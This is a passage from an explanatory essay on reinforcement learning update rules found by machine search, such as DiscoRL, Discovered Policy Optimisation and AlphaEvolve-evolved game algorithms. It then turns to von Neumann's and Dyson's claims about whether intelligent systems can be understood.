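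### Learning rules found by machines

Instead of choosing a learner's rules themselves, people can let a computer look for them. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes after each experience. A classic rule written by people is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from situation s, r is the reward it has just received, and s′ is the situation it is in now. If V(s) is 5, r is 1, V(s′) is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 5.5. The rule fits on one line and contains a human idea, which is that an agent should predict its future reward.

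*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a way for a machine to search for alternatives to such ideas. The method searches for both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) took this much further. It used a neural network as the update rule and trained it across many agents and environments, adjusting it so that agents using it earned more reward. Some of the agents' predictions have no predefined meaning, and the search determines what they are used for. The resulting rule outperformed leading hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

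People can understand this rule only in part. Oh and colleagues checked what the predictions were related to and found that they picked up features of the near future that standard methods don't capture, such as upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's choices were about to become. But the rule itself is a set of weights, and Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* code release provides it in that form. Engineers can explain the procedure that found the rule, but they can't explain the rule line by line as they could an ordinary learning procedure, and have to study it as they would any other trained network.

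A narrower search can produce something more readable. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* kept a framework that people had designed and let a machine learn only one part of it, the "drift" function, which discourages an agent from changing its behaviour too much at once. The researchers worked out what the learned function was doing and wrote a new algorithm as an explicit formula. In their experiments on simulated robots, the new algorithm performed as well as the best existing methods.

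Another option is to search through programs written in ordinary code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* used AlphaEvolve, which has language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the better ones, to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. These algorithms track how much better each alternative move would have done. One new version adjusts how quickly it discounts old results based on how much recent ones fluctuate. Anyone who can program can read that rule, though understanding why it helps may take more work.

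In all these projects, people still chose the search space, the test environments and the score. The readable results came from searches in which people had fixed more of the structure beforehand.

### Von Neumann and Dyson

In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that some objects may be their own simplest description. His example was how we see that two shapes are alike. A triangle is easy to define, but a description of every kind of visual resemblance might be longer and harder to use than a wiring diagram of the part of the brain that recognises resemblance.

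A single shorter description of such an object would refute von Neumann's suggestion for that object. Researchers have found shorter descriptions of some small networks, such as Nanda and colleagues' formula for a network that does modular addition. Image recognisers are closer to what von Neumann had in mind, and researchers have partly compressed those but have no short description that does the same job. Confirming his suggestion is much harder. Gregory Chaitin proved that, beyond a certain limit, a given system of axioms can't prove that any particular string has no shorter program. Repeated failures to find a shorter description would make von Neumann's suggestion more plausible but wouldn't prove it.

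The historian George Dyson has made a stronger claim, which he calls the third law of artificial intelligence. In a 2019 essay, he wrote that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. He added that people may still build such a system, because they can make something without understanding it.

Dyson's law fits what we know about language models if understanding one means being able to explain the trained network. If it is enough to understand the architecture and learning rule, today's models may already be counterexamples. Whether the law holds also depends on what counts as intelligence. Engineers understood how Deep Blue chose its moves, but many people stopped regarding chess as a test of intelligence once a machine could win by searching. A test of the law should therefore define intelligent behaviour in advance. Lillicrap and Kording's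 standard would be a good test of understanding. By that standard, the law would be false if someone could explain an intelligent system well enough to write a similar one by hand, without training.
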